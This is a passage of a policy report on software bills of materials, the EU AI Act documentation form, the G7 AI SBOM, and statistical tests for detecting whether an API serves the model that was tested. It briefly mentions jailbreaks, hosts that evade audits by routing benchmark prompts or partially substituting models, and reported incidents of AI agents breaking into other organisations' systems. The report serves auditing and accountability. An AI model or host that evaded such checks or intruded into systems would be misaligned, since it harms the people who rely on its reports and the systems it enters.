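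Vought's complaint about compliance is a fair criticism of the attestation form, which added a signature but no evidence. It applies less well to the SBOM, which a buyer can compare with the product. The memo still makes both optional. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the practical effect as a move from uniform requirements to rules that differ by agency.

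Six months before the memo, some federal staff had told Hamer and colleagues that they had the opposite problem of too little central backing. Some vendors said they could not produce an SBOM. Others handed over partial ones or admitted to using open-source software without naming it. The vendors argued that agencies could not force them to provide a full list unless the government directly required one. One participant said that their agency's size had helped in these disputes, but smaller agencies lack that leverage and sometimes have no alternative vendor. Under M-26-05, agencies may ask for an SBOM, as they could before, but each must persuade vendors on its own.

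### Where SBOMs are compulsory

Product regulation imposes firmer duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, and they must comply in full by December 2027. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit an SBOM to the Food and Drug Administration when they apply to sell a new device.

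Both rules give regulators access to the list, but neither guarantees that customers will see it. The EU law lets manufacturers decide whether to share the SBOM with users. A hospital or insurer that wants to search its suppliers' lists for the next component with a flaw like Log4j's therefore needs a contract clause that gives it access to them.

### How accurate the lists are

Balliu and colleagues ran six SBOM generators on their 26 Java projects and compared the results with the dependencies reported by Maven, which builds the projects. Of the 156 runs, 37 failed or produced a list with no dependencies. The researchers excluded these runs, which makes the tools look better, and scored the other 119 lists on precision (the share of listed components that were correct) and recall (the share of actual components that the tool listed).

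The best tool, Build-Info-Go, averaged 94% precision and 87% recall. OpenRewrite had 96% precision but only 39% recall. Its entries were nearly always correct, but it missed most of the components. The weakest tool, jbom, listed 125 components for a project that had 54, and only 29 of its entries were correct.

Some of the gaps reflect a disagreement about what belongs on the list. Maven's record includes packages that developers use only for testing, which OpenRewrite deliberately leaves out. Customers never receive the test packages, but an attacker could use one to tamper with the software while the supplier is building it. The researchers acknowledged that their benchmark covers only one stage of production and that some tools may have been meant to describe another.

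*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. It checked the results against lockfiles, in which a package manager records the exact version of every dependency. For JavaScript, cdxgen found about 99% of the packages, while Syft found 44% and Trivy 33%. Syft and Trivy scored low largely because they left out packages that only developers need. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages required by the finished software and none of the 4,930 used in development.

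A buyer could allow for such a rule if the tool applied it consistently. But Syft listed both kinds of package in projects that used a different package manager, and Trivy was meant to exclude development packages but included some. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists.

Prado and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to the standards, which specify in detail how to describe a component but not which components to include. Two suppliers could therefore produce very different lists for the same program without either making a false statement. A buyer who finds a missing component may have caught an error, or the supplier's tool may simply be designed to list less. The researchers warn that the choice of tool could itself lead to unnoticed violations of the Cyber Resilience Act.

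SBOM generators are not getting closer to agreeing on which packages a project contains. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python in October 2024, then ran newer versions a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. In the first round, pairs of tools agreed on an average of 8% to 13% of packages, depending on the language. In the second, they agreed on 7% to 9%. The newer versions agreed with their own predecessors on only about half the packages on average.

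The averages are low partly because two of the tools, ScanCode and ORT, matched the others poorly. But even the best pair agreed on only 64% of packages, and only for Java. The researchers also checked 100 Python projects by hand. The highest recall was 58.5%, from a GitHub tool that produced usable lists for just 36 of the projects. Every tool identified the correct licence less than a fifth of the time.

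Entries can also be incomplete. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the SBOMs that the code-hosting site GitHub generates automatically, found that many lack exact version numbers. If the insurer's list showed log4j-core without a version, the insurer's software would have to either raise an alarm that might be false or ignore the component.

All of these studies ran tools on public code. A commercial supplier that controls its own build process may produce more accurate lists, and one that wants to hide an embarrassing component may produce less accurate lists. The results still show that an honest supplier can easily send out an inaccurate one.

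### Whether buyers read them

In a Linux Foundation survey cited by Wang and colleagues, 90% of 341 organisations said they were adopting SBOMs or planning to, but this does not show that they use the lists they receive. For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) interviewed 61 people at nine software companies in the United States and Europe, and found that measures against attacks through software components were still in the early stages of adoption. The companies had mature security teams and had chosen to have their supply-chain work assessed, so an ordinary buyer is unlikely to be further ahead.

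Poor data makes the lists hard to use. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research, found that the tools that generate SBOMs are often immature and their output is often incomplete and inconsistent. A participant in the 2025 federal meeting called the quality of SBOMs and tools frustrating, and others noted that a list is useful only after the buyer combines it with information about vulnerabilities. Participants in earlier meetings with industry had concluded that producing SBOMs had become a formality. Still, one official said comparing the lists for successive versions of a product helped, because only the changed components then needed review.

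Suppliers have little reason to correct their lists if buyers do not read them. A supplier that sends the insurer a list missing half the components risks little if the insurer files it unopened. This is the paper compliance that Vought complained about, but the buyer's neglect causes it as much as the supplier's does.

### The 2026 Minimum Elements

In July 2026 CISA and 17 partner agencies from around the world replaced the US government's 2021 standard for SBOMs with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new standard creates no legal duty, but buyers can copy it into their contracts. It raises the number of data fields from seven to 17, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The new fields include a hash for each component, the author's digital signature, the tool that generated the list, and the stage of production at which it was generated.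 Knowing the tool and the stage would help a buyer interpret the differences the studies found.

The new standard also calls for listing every component, however deeply nested, whereas the 2021 version expected only top-level dependencies. CISA wants buyers to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect a product if the flawed component is not on its list. That requires a complete list, because a single omission could falsely reassure the insurer about a future flaw like the one in Log4j.

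Authors should now state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld, and buyers may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. A buyer can negotiate for information marked "withheld" because the supplier has admitted to having it. An answer of "unknown" is harder to challenge, as it was with the companies that could not determine where their minerals came from. But that answer is a false statement if an engineer's email later shows that the supplier did know.

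The signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. If a supplier signs a list that omits half the components, the insurer's software will still report that the signature is valid.

CISA recognises this limit and places the accuracy, coverage and completeness of the data outside the scope of the Minimum Elements. Yet in an appendix to the same document, CISA says SBOM quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The October 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues do little to support that claim, at least for lists that come straight from a tool. Buyers should instead follow the advice in the main text and look for unlisted components themselves.

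### Checking the list against the software

The insurer has a copy of the portal, so it can take the product apart, which the laptop company could not do with its capacitors. CISA suggests binary analysis tools, which look for known components inside finished program files. One federal participant asks suppliers for their source code and generates an SBOM from it. Another described studying how a vendor's software behaves and confronting the vendor with the results.

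Scanning is much better at showing that a list is wrong than at showing that it is complete. If the insurer finds Log4j in the portal and the SBOM does not mention it, the list has an omission, even if the scanner missed many other components. To confirm that nothing is missing, the insurer would need a scanner that finds everything. Of the six tools that Balliu and colleagues tested, only jbom worked from the finished program file, which is often all a buyer has. It was also the least accurate, and in one project it correctly identified only 2 of 109 dependencies. Log4j was hard to find with ordinary scanners because it sat so deep inside other components, so CISA and others had to build special tools for it.

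For a more exact check, the insurer can compute the hash of the log4j-core file in its portal and compare it with the hash in the SBOM and the hash of Apache's published version. If the file matches the SBOM but not Apache's version, the supplier may have shipped a modified copy under the original name.

A mismatch can also occur without tampering. Wang and colleagues found cases in which two tools gave different hashes for what appeared to be the same file, although both calculated them the same way. They attributed this to unclear rules for naming files and for reproducing the hashes. Such mismatches could create false alarms, but a buyer who has the files can investigate them.

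### When the supplier runs the software

The insurer loses most of these checks if the supplier runs the portal on its own servers, because the insurer then receives web pages instead of program files and has nothing to scan or hash. The supplier could still send a signed SBOM with a hash for every component, but the insurer could not tell whether the list described the software running that day.

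M-26-05 deals with part of this problem. It says that agencies that ask a cloud supplier for an SBOM should specify that it must cover the "runtime production environment". Covington's lawyers take this to mean the live system that provides the service, so a list drawn from a test system would not be enough. The clause makes the supplier's promise more precise and would help in a lawsuit, but only the supplier can compare the list with the live system.

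Online services also change often. CISA warns that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm suppliers and customers, and suggests that customers fetch snapshots automatically. It maintains that SBOMs for online services keep all the usual benefits of transparency. If the supplier is honest and careful, its list would let the insurer search for Log4j in seconds, but the insurer would have to trust that the list was accurate.

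Outsiders can sometimes test a server for a particular flaw. In December 2021, researchers and criminals scanned the internet for servers that reacted to the Log4j attack. Any server that reacted was vulnerable, whatever its owner had told customers, but the lack of a reaction did not prove that Log4j was absent, because a firewall might have blocked the test. A customer would also need the supplier's permission to run such a test, and could look only for known flaws.

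The insurer also uses its language model through a service on another company's computers. CISA's standard applies to AI systems because they are software, so an SBOM could list the ordinary packages that help run the service. The standard has no fields for a model's training data or safety tests. CISA leaves that information to separate guidance, which it published with its G7 partners in May 2026.

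## The EU model documentation form and the G7 bill of materials for AI

Two recent documents cover details of a model's training and data that an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) leaves out. The EU's Model Documentation Form, from July 2025, sets out what a provider should record about its model under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a voluntary list of entries for what they call an "SBOM for AI". All of this information reaches a buyer as the provider's attestation, and only some of it can be turned into something the buyer could check.

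### What the AI Act entitles a builder to

Article 53 of the Act requires two sets of documents for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Annex XI describes the fuller set, which is for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They receive it only if the AI Office asks for it.

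Article 53(1)(b) requires a shorter set of documentation for companies that build AI systems on the model ("downstream providers"). It must let these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act, and include at least the items in Annex XII. The model's provider may still protect its trade secrets. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

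The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the two annexes in one form. Independent experts drafted the Code, and providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must meet its transparency duties another way.

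Signatories promise to give builders their part of the form without being asked. A builder can also request further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the signatory should answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. This promise, too, is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Who receives which fields

The form has a column of tick boxes for each recipient: the AI Office, national authorities and builders. The table groups the main fields.

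| Field | Builders | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions covered, release dates | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | No | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range | Exact figure for the AI Office, a range for national authorities |
| Intended or prohibited uses, and suitable kinds of system | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware, software and other means of integration | Yes | No |
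| Types of data, broad categories of source, and how the provider cleaned the data | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained the data, and its measures against bias | No | Yes |
| Training process, in about 400 words, and the reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used in training | No | Yes |
| Results of safety tests | No such field | No such field |

The fillable version, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, has the same ticks as the official text of the Code.

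If the form contained false entries, a company building on the model could detect few of them. It can test the stated maximum input by sending the model a very long document, and it will soon notice if the integration instructions are wrong. But it can't tell from the model's answers whether the provider trained on user data, which is one of the checkboxes under data sources. A statement of intended uses describes the provider's intentions, so there is hardly anything to test.

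The authenticity field would matter most for a chain of custody, but builders do not receive it. The form suggests a secure hash for a model that the provider distributes as a file, and a web address for one that runs as an online service. The address shows where the insurer from the first section sends its policyholders' letters, but not which model processes them, so an authority that received this entry would learn little more than the insurer already knows.

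### Safety test results

The form does not give safety test results to any recipient. The nearest entries are a description of the data used in testing and a list of any extra materials the provider offers, which may include its evaluation code. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists known limitations among the details the form covers, but the form has no field for them, so a company building on the model has to use its right to ask the provider for that information.

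For example, the insurer could ask how often the model misquotes long documents. The question is clearly about limitations, so a signatory should answer it. The insurer would then have a written figure, but no test records to check it against.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Code's safety chapter also requires providers of the most capable models to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The providers must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with outside evaluators involved.

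The documents from this process go to the AI Office. In its *Code of Practice Position Paper* on a draft of the Code, the appliedAI Institute for Europe objected that builders would not see the provider's decisions about risk and might adopt models more slowly as a result. Builders see what the provider publishes, for instance in a system card.

Some secrecy is reasonable here, because a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help an attacker. That reason is much weaker for the fields on bias and design choices, which builders also do not receive, though some of them need this information.

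### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants. A third-party model scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description, and a recruiter chooses from the resulting shortlist. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so the firm must show through a conformity assessment that its tool meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The firm is legally responsible even where the model's provider holds the relevant facts.

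Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to break these requirements down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Three of the questions show how much the firm can answer for itself:

- **Could the scores discriminate?** The firm can submit CVs that differ only in a name or a career break and compare the scores. This is real evidence about the tool. It does not reveal what the model's provider did about bias in the training data, because the provider describes those measures only to the authorities.
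- **Can the firm see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts done by other companies' components?** With a closed model, an honest firm has to answer no. The evidence that Punzi and colleagues suggest includes the model card from the provider.
- **Could a fault in another company's system cause errors?** The firm can monitor the scores for sudden shifts and prepare a fallback, but it does not control when the provider updates the model.

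In the second answer, the firm supports its own attestation with someone else's. An assessor who read the file would find the model card in the right place but could not tell whether the card was accurate. Samsung did much the same when it answered questions about a smelter by citing the smelter's audit.

The study is based on a reading of the law, and its questions have not yet been tried on a tool in use. It therefore shows where facts are missing but not how often a builder fails an assessment because of it. More disclosure would not supply all the missing facts. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's provider can't foresee risks that appear only once someone combines the model with particular tools and deploys it, so the hiring firm would have to test its product even if it had the complete form.

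The recruiter's employer, which is the deployer, gets less information than the firm does. Article 53 gives it no right to information from the model's provider, because it is not building anything. It receives the tool and the firm's instructions for use, which must state how accurate the tool is. An insurer that buys a finished claims system also has no such right. Rejected applicants are one step further from the model's provider. The employer must tell them that AI played a role and, if they ask, explain the main elements of the decision, using whatever information has reached it through two other companies.

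National authorities may know more about the model than the firm they are assessing. The Code expects them to request the model's documentation through the AI Office when they examine a high-risk system built on another company's model. An official could then read 400 words on the training process that the firm has never seen. If the official noticed a problem with the model, the firm would benefit, but only after it had put its tool on the market.

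### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The hiring firm has more time to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. The rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. The duty to document general-purpose models was already in force and was not postponed.

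The Omnibus also strengthened a duty to cooperate, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe. It applies when a company takes an existing AI system, such as a general chatbot, and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then do three things that go well beyond the form:

- supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess whether the system complies;
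- disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails;
- give targeted technical access, including for testing.

Technical access is the most valuable of these, since it could let the new provider produce its own evidence. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider can avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, though this would turn away customers who would rely on the system for high-risk uses. The duty also covers only systems, while the hiring firm in the example builds directly on a model.

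The Act relies on contracts for that case. Article 25(4) requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information, access and help. The Act also provides for the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues found that none had appeared.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

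The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. One set of questions covered safety and the other covered copyright and transparency. A provider that answers the AI Office with half-truths risks a fine, but it may face no penalty for doing the same on a customer's questionnaire.

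The EU AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent its questions after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

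A customer in the AI Office's position would have had to accept the documents or find another supplier. The AI Office can insist on more, and it can examine a model directly, which would be full verification. But it has little capacity to do so. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and the Omnibus urges the Commission to provide enough staff.

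National supervision of builders and deployers is further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point. The deadline was August 2025.

Builders now have a channel for reporting model providers whose documentation is inadequate, but it is too early to know what such reports will lead to. By early December 2026, the AI Office did not appear to have announced any fine or any finding that a provider's form was false. No provider appears to have published a completed form either, although the Code encourages signatories to consider doing so. Outsiders therefore can't compare a provider's form with its system card or with other providers' forms.

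### The seven groups of fields in the G7 guidance

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists 50 optional entries, in seven groups, for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, in addition to those in an ordinary SBOM. The guidance describes what to write in each field but not how a recipient would check it, so the last column below gives this report's assessment of that.

| Group | Examples of entries | What a recipient could check |
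|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, signature, date, tool that made the list | The signature |
| System | Components, data flows, use of customers' data | Types of input and output; the components too, if the recipient runs the system |
| Models | Version, hash, training methods, known limitations | Hash, size and architecture, if it has the weights; otherwise only some limitations, by testing |
| Datasets | Source, licence, sensitivity, hash | The contents and licence of a public dataset, but rarely whether the developer trained on it |
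| Infrastructure | Supporting software and hardware | Nearly everything on its own machines, and nearly nothing on the provider's |
| Security properties | Access controls, input filters, certificates | Certificates, by asking whoever issued them; filters, by trying to get past them |
| Performance | Resistance to manipulation, uptime, response time | Uptime and response time; resistance to manipulation, if the test is public |

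How much a recipient can verify depends more on its access to the model than on the wording of the fields. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it can check entries in most of the groups. The insurer, which rents its model, can time the responses and attack the filters, but has to take the provider's word for the training methods and the internal access controls.

If the insurer draws up an SBOM for its own claims agent, it cannot compute the model hash because it does not have the model file. Under the guidance, it should then enter "unknown". The provider has the file and could supply a real hash, but the insurer would have nothing to compare it with.

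Such a hash would still be of some use if the provider also printed it in its system card, because the insurer would then have a written claim that the tested model and the delivered one are identical. An auditor or regulator with access to the provider's servers could later find that claim to be false. The EU form does not give the builder even that claim.

The G7 list is also better on limitations, which it includes in the model's description. It has no field for the results of safety tests, such as the rate of misleading answers, because its performance fields cover security and operations. A provider could add a link to its system card. The working group considered an entry for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with this differently. Such an entry would matter for the insurer's agent.

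The group does not claim that its list is enough, and says users must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Licence labels that lose their history

Both documents include the model's licence, and the G7 list adds the licence of each dataset. Licences are among the few entries that outsiders can trace using public information, at least for open models. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced them from datasets to models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing both, and then to applications on GitHub.

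The researchers linked 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications into 232,270 chains, each containing one dataset, one model and one application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no known licence. In 91,067 chains, a dataset or model with an unknown licence was followed by a later model or application with a definite one. Nobody has established the rights behind that later licence, but its label looks the same as any other.

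One popular model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labelled with a licence that allows almost any use, and 1,656 of the applications include it. Its page lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, so by default their creators keep all rights, and three have licences that require anyone who adapts the data to pass on the same terms.

Restrictions also get dropped when every licence is known. Of the fully labelled chains, 15,678 began with a dataset that had such a pass-it-on requirement, and the requirement reached the application in 739 of them (4.7%). Permissive licences were kept in 95.1% of cases. Jewitt and colleagues think developers who can't satisfy a restriction may choose a permissive label or none.

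A changed label can still be correct. The researchers compared labels rather than the legal texts, and it can be legally hard to determine whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it. They also counted vague labels such as "other" as unknown, which may inflate that group. Developers declare the training data for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the developers of the rest are more or less careful.

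Even so, an SBOM for AI that copied the model's label would repeat the error, perhaps with a valid signature. Smuggled coltan acquired genuine tags in a similar way, because the record began after the ore's origin had been lost. Unlike a buyer of that ore, a buyer of an open model can sometimes recover the missing history by looking up the licences of the datasets named on the model's page. A builder using a closed model can't do this, because it sees only broad categories of data source and not the names of the datasets.

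### The case for common forms

Although few of the entries can be checked, one reason to fill in the forms is convenience. If every buyer writes its own questionnaire, providers answer the same questions in many different ways, and buyers can't easily compare two models or notice what a provider has left out. Common fields make omissions visible, but the answers can still be uninformative, as the shared template for conflict minerals surveys showed.

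A completed form is also a statement that others can later use against its author. Signatories must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's launch. If a provider leaves the box for user data empty and an employee later reveals that it trained on customers' conversations, the dated form is evidence that the provider made a false statement. The experiment by Dulleck and colleagues suggests that such evidence is most useful where a false statement has consequences for the seller.

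The strongest argument for the EU form is that a regulator can check its claims. A deployer can collect evidence from the outside, such as a log of answers that contradict a stated limitation, but can't inspect the developer's internal records. The AI Office can, though it doesn't see how the model behaves in thousands of products. If a deployer reports a contradiction, the AI Office has a reason to ask for the records behind the entry, which could show that the entry is false. Nobody has yet shown in public that this works, and deployers may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

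To do any of this, the insurer has to know which model the form describes. The model name field must list the versions that the documentation covers, so the insurer can check it for the model name returned with each answer. If the name is missing, the insurer has found a gap in the documentation. If the name is listed, the insurer still needs a way to tell whether it refers to the same model as when the provider filled in the form.

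## Whether the model being served is the model that was tested

A matching name is weak evidence that the model being served is the one that was tested, because the provider supplies both names and can change several parts of the system without changing the name.

### What can change behind a fixed name

| Part | Example of a change | What the insurer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further or moves the name to a newer model | Different decisions on the same letter |
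| Numerical precision | The provider stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation) | A few more mistakes, perhaps too few to notice |
| System prompt | The provider adds an instruction to be more cautious | More requests for missing documents |
| Filters | The provider tightens a safety classifier | Refusals to process a letter about a violent burglary |
| Routing | The provider sends some requests to another model or server at busy times | Answers that vary with the time of day |

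Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects the behaviour users see and the provider does not disclose it.

An alias, such as a model family's name, is meant to point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Over 19 months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the alias deepseek-chat. DeepSeek announced these changes, but a customer that tested deepseek-chat once and ignored the release notes would soon have been relying on a test of a different model.

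Other changes are accidents or sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok ran with a wrongly modified system prompt on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). One cause was a routing error that sent requests to misconfigured servers.

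Providers also have good reasons to keep changing their systems, such as responding to new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), replacing hardware and making their software faster. A provider that froze the whole system on the day of the safety tests would leave its known weaknesses unfixed. The system can change, but the insurer needs to know when it has changed and which test results still apply.

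### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well providers support this. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that sell access to other companies' models. One researcher answered 29 questions about each provider, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access (the interface through which a customer's software reaches the model). The other then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported the scores. Where every provider scored zero on a question, they searched specifically for counterexamples.

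| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |
| Leaves benchmarking unrestricted in its terms | 3 |

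A second rater might have scored some questions differently, so the overall ranking is uncertain. OpenAI has the most points, but Cohere has a slightly higher share of the points available to it. The zero is more reliable because a single counterexample would have overturned it. It does not mean that any provider swapped a model, since the scorecard measures only what outsiders can see.

Anthropic has partly succeeded in linking its test results to the model it serves. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. But for some dangerous capabilities, the card gives the highest score among several internal versions, including some with their safeguards removed. This is a cautious way to report risk, but the score may not describe the model customers use.

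### From GPT-5's system card to its API

Even when a model is well documented, a customer may be unable to tell whether it is using the version that was tested. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants and lists the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. A customer that wants a fixed version requests a dated snapshot from the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't identify which dated snapshot produced the scores, so the customer can't match them to the version it uses. OpenAI could fix this by printing the dated name next to the scores.

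The customer would then have a precise claim but no way to check it, because no public mechanism shows that the weights, system prompt and classifiers served under the model's name match those that were tested. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, because they apply to the whole service and not to particular versions.

Buying the model through a cloud host adds another difference. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. A refusal rate from the system card might therefore be wrong for an insurer using GPT-5 through Azure, even if the weights are identical. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

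### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Customers could test the service themselves, but six of the nine providers restrict this in their terms. Cohere forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which could also cover benchmarking.

The count of six is strict. The broader clauses are unlikely to stop an insurer from testing its own claims agent, because the insurer is not building a rival to Claude or Gemini. They pose a greater risk to other AI developers and perhaps to firms that publish comparisons. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Cohere's wording could apply to an ordinary customer, which should get written permission to test before it signs.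 Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for outsiders who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

The most direct test is to send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. Even if the models are identical, their answers can differ because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. Answers can also differ when this randomness is switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched it off for two open-weight models and sent 100 prompts to their own copies and to commercial services. The answers never matched exactly, probably because the services use different hardware and software.

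Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers. Their method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. It measures the difference between the sets by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two answers from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is zero.

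Suppose the insurer asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The trusted copy returns "yes" 90% of the time, and the service returns it 60% of the time. The value of k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the service match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

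For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). Because the tester has only samples, the estimated MMD will rarely be zero, even if the sources are the same. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If the original MMD is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

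Gao and colleagues simulated the test with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Its median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against models they had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their output). It was much less likely to detect a small cut in precision from 32 to 16 bits. It always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

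In summer 2024, they then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

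A failed test does not show what the host changed or whether the change was harmful. Cai and colleagues warn that a difference in the software used to run the same weights can alone produce a large maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

### Partial substitution

A dishonest host can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a quantised Llama model and the rest from the original, the MMD test did no better than chance. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

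*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to address both problems. It takes one answer per prompt from the service and checks where that answer ranks among many from a local copy of the model. Because the test doesn't repeat prompts, its requests look more like ordinary traffic. An insurer could also use real letters as prompts, which the host could not recognise as a test.

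*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the further problem that honest hosts choose different settings. Its test measures how unlikely each answer would be from the claimed model. It adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as a higher temperature (which makes word choice more random), then counts the answers that still look unusual.

The researchers ran this test on two open-weight models, using 200 requests per test and having a cheaper model answer 10% of them. The test detected the main substitute for each model 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. On each of 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests. When the researchers set the tests by Gao and by Zhu to tolerate the same honest variation, neither caught any of the 10% substitutions.

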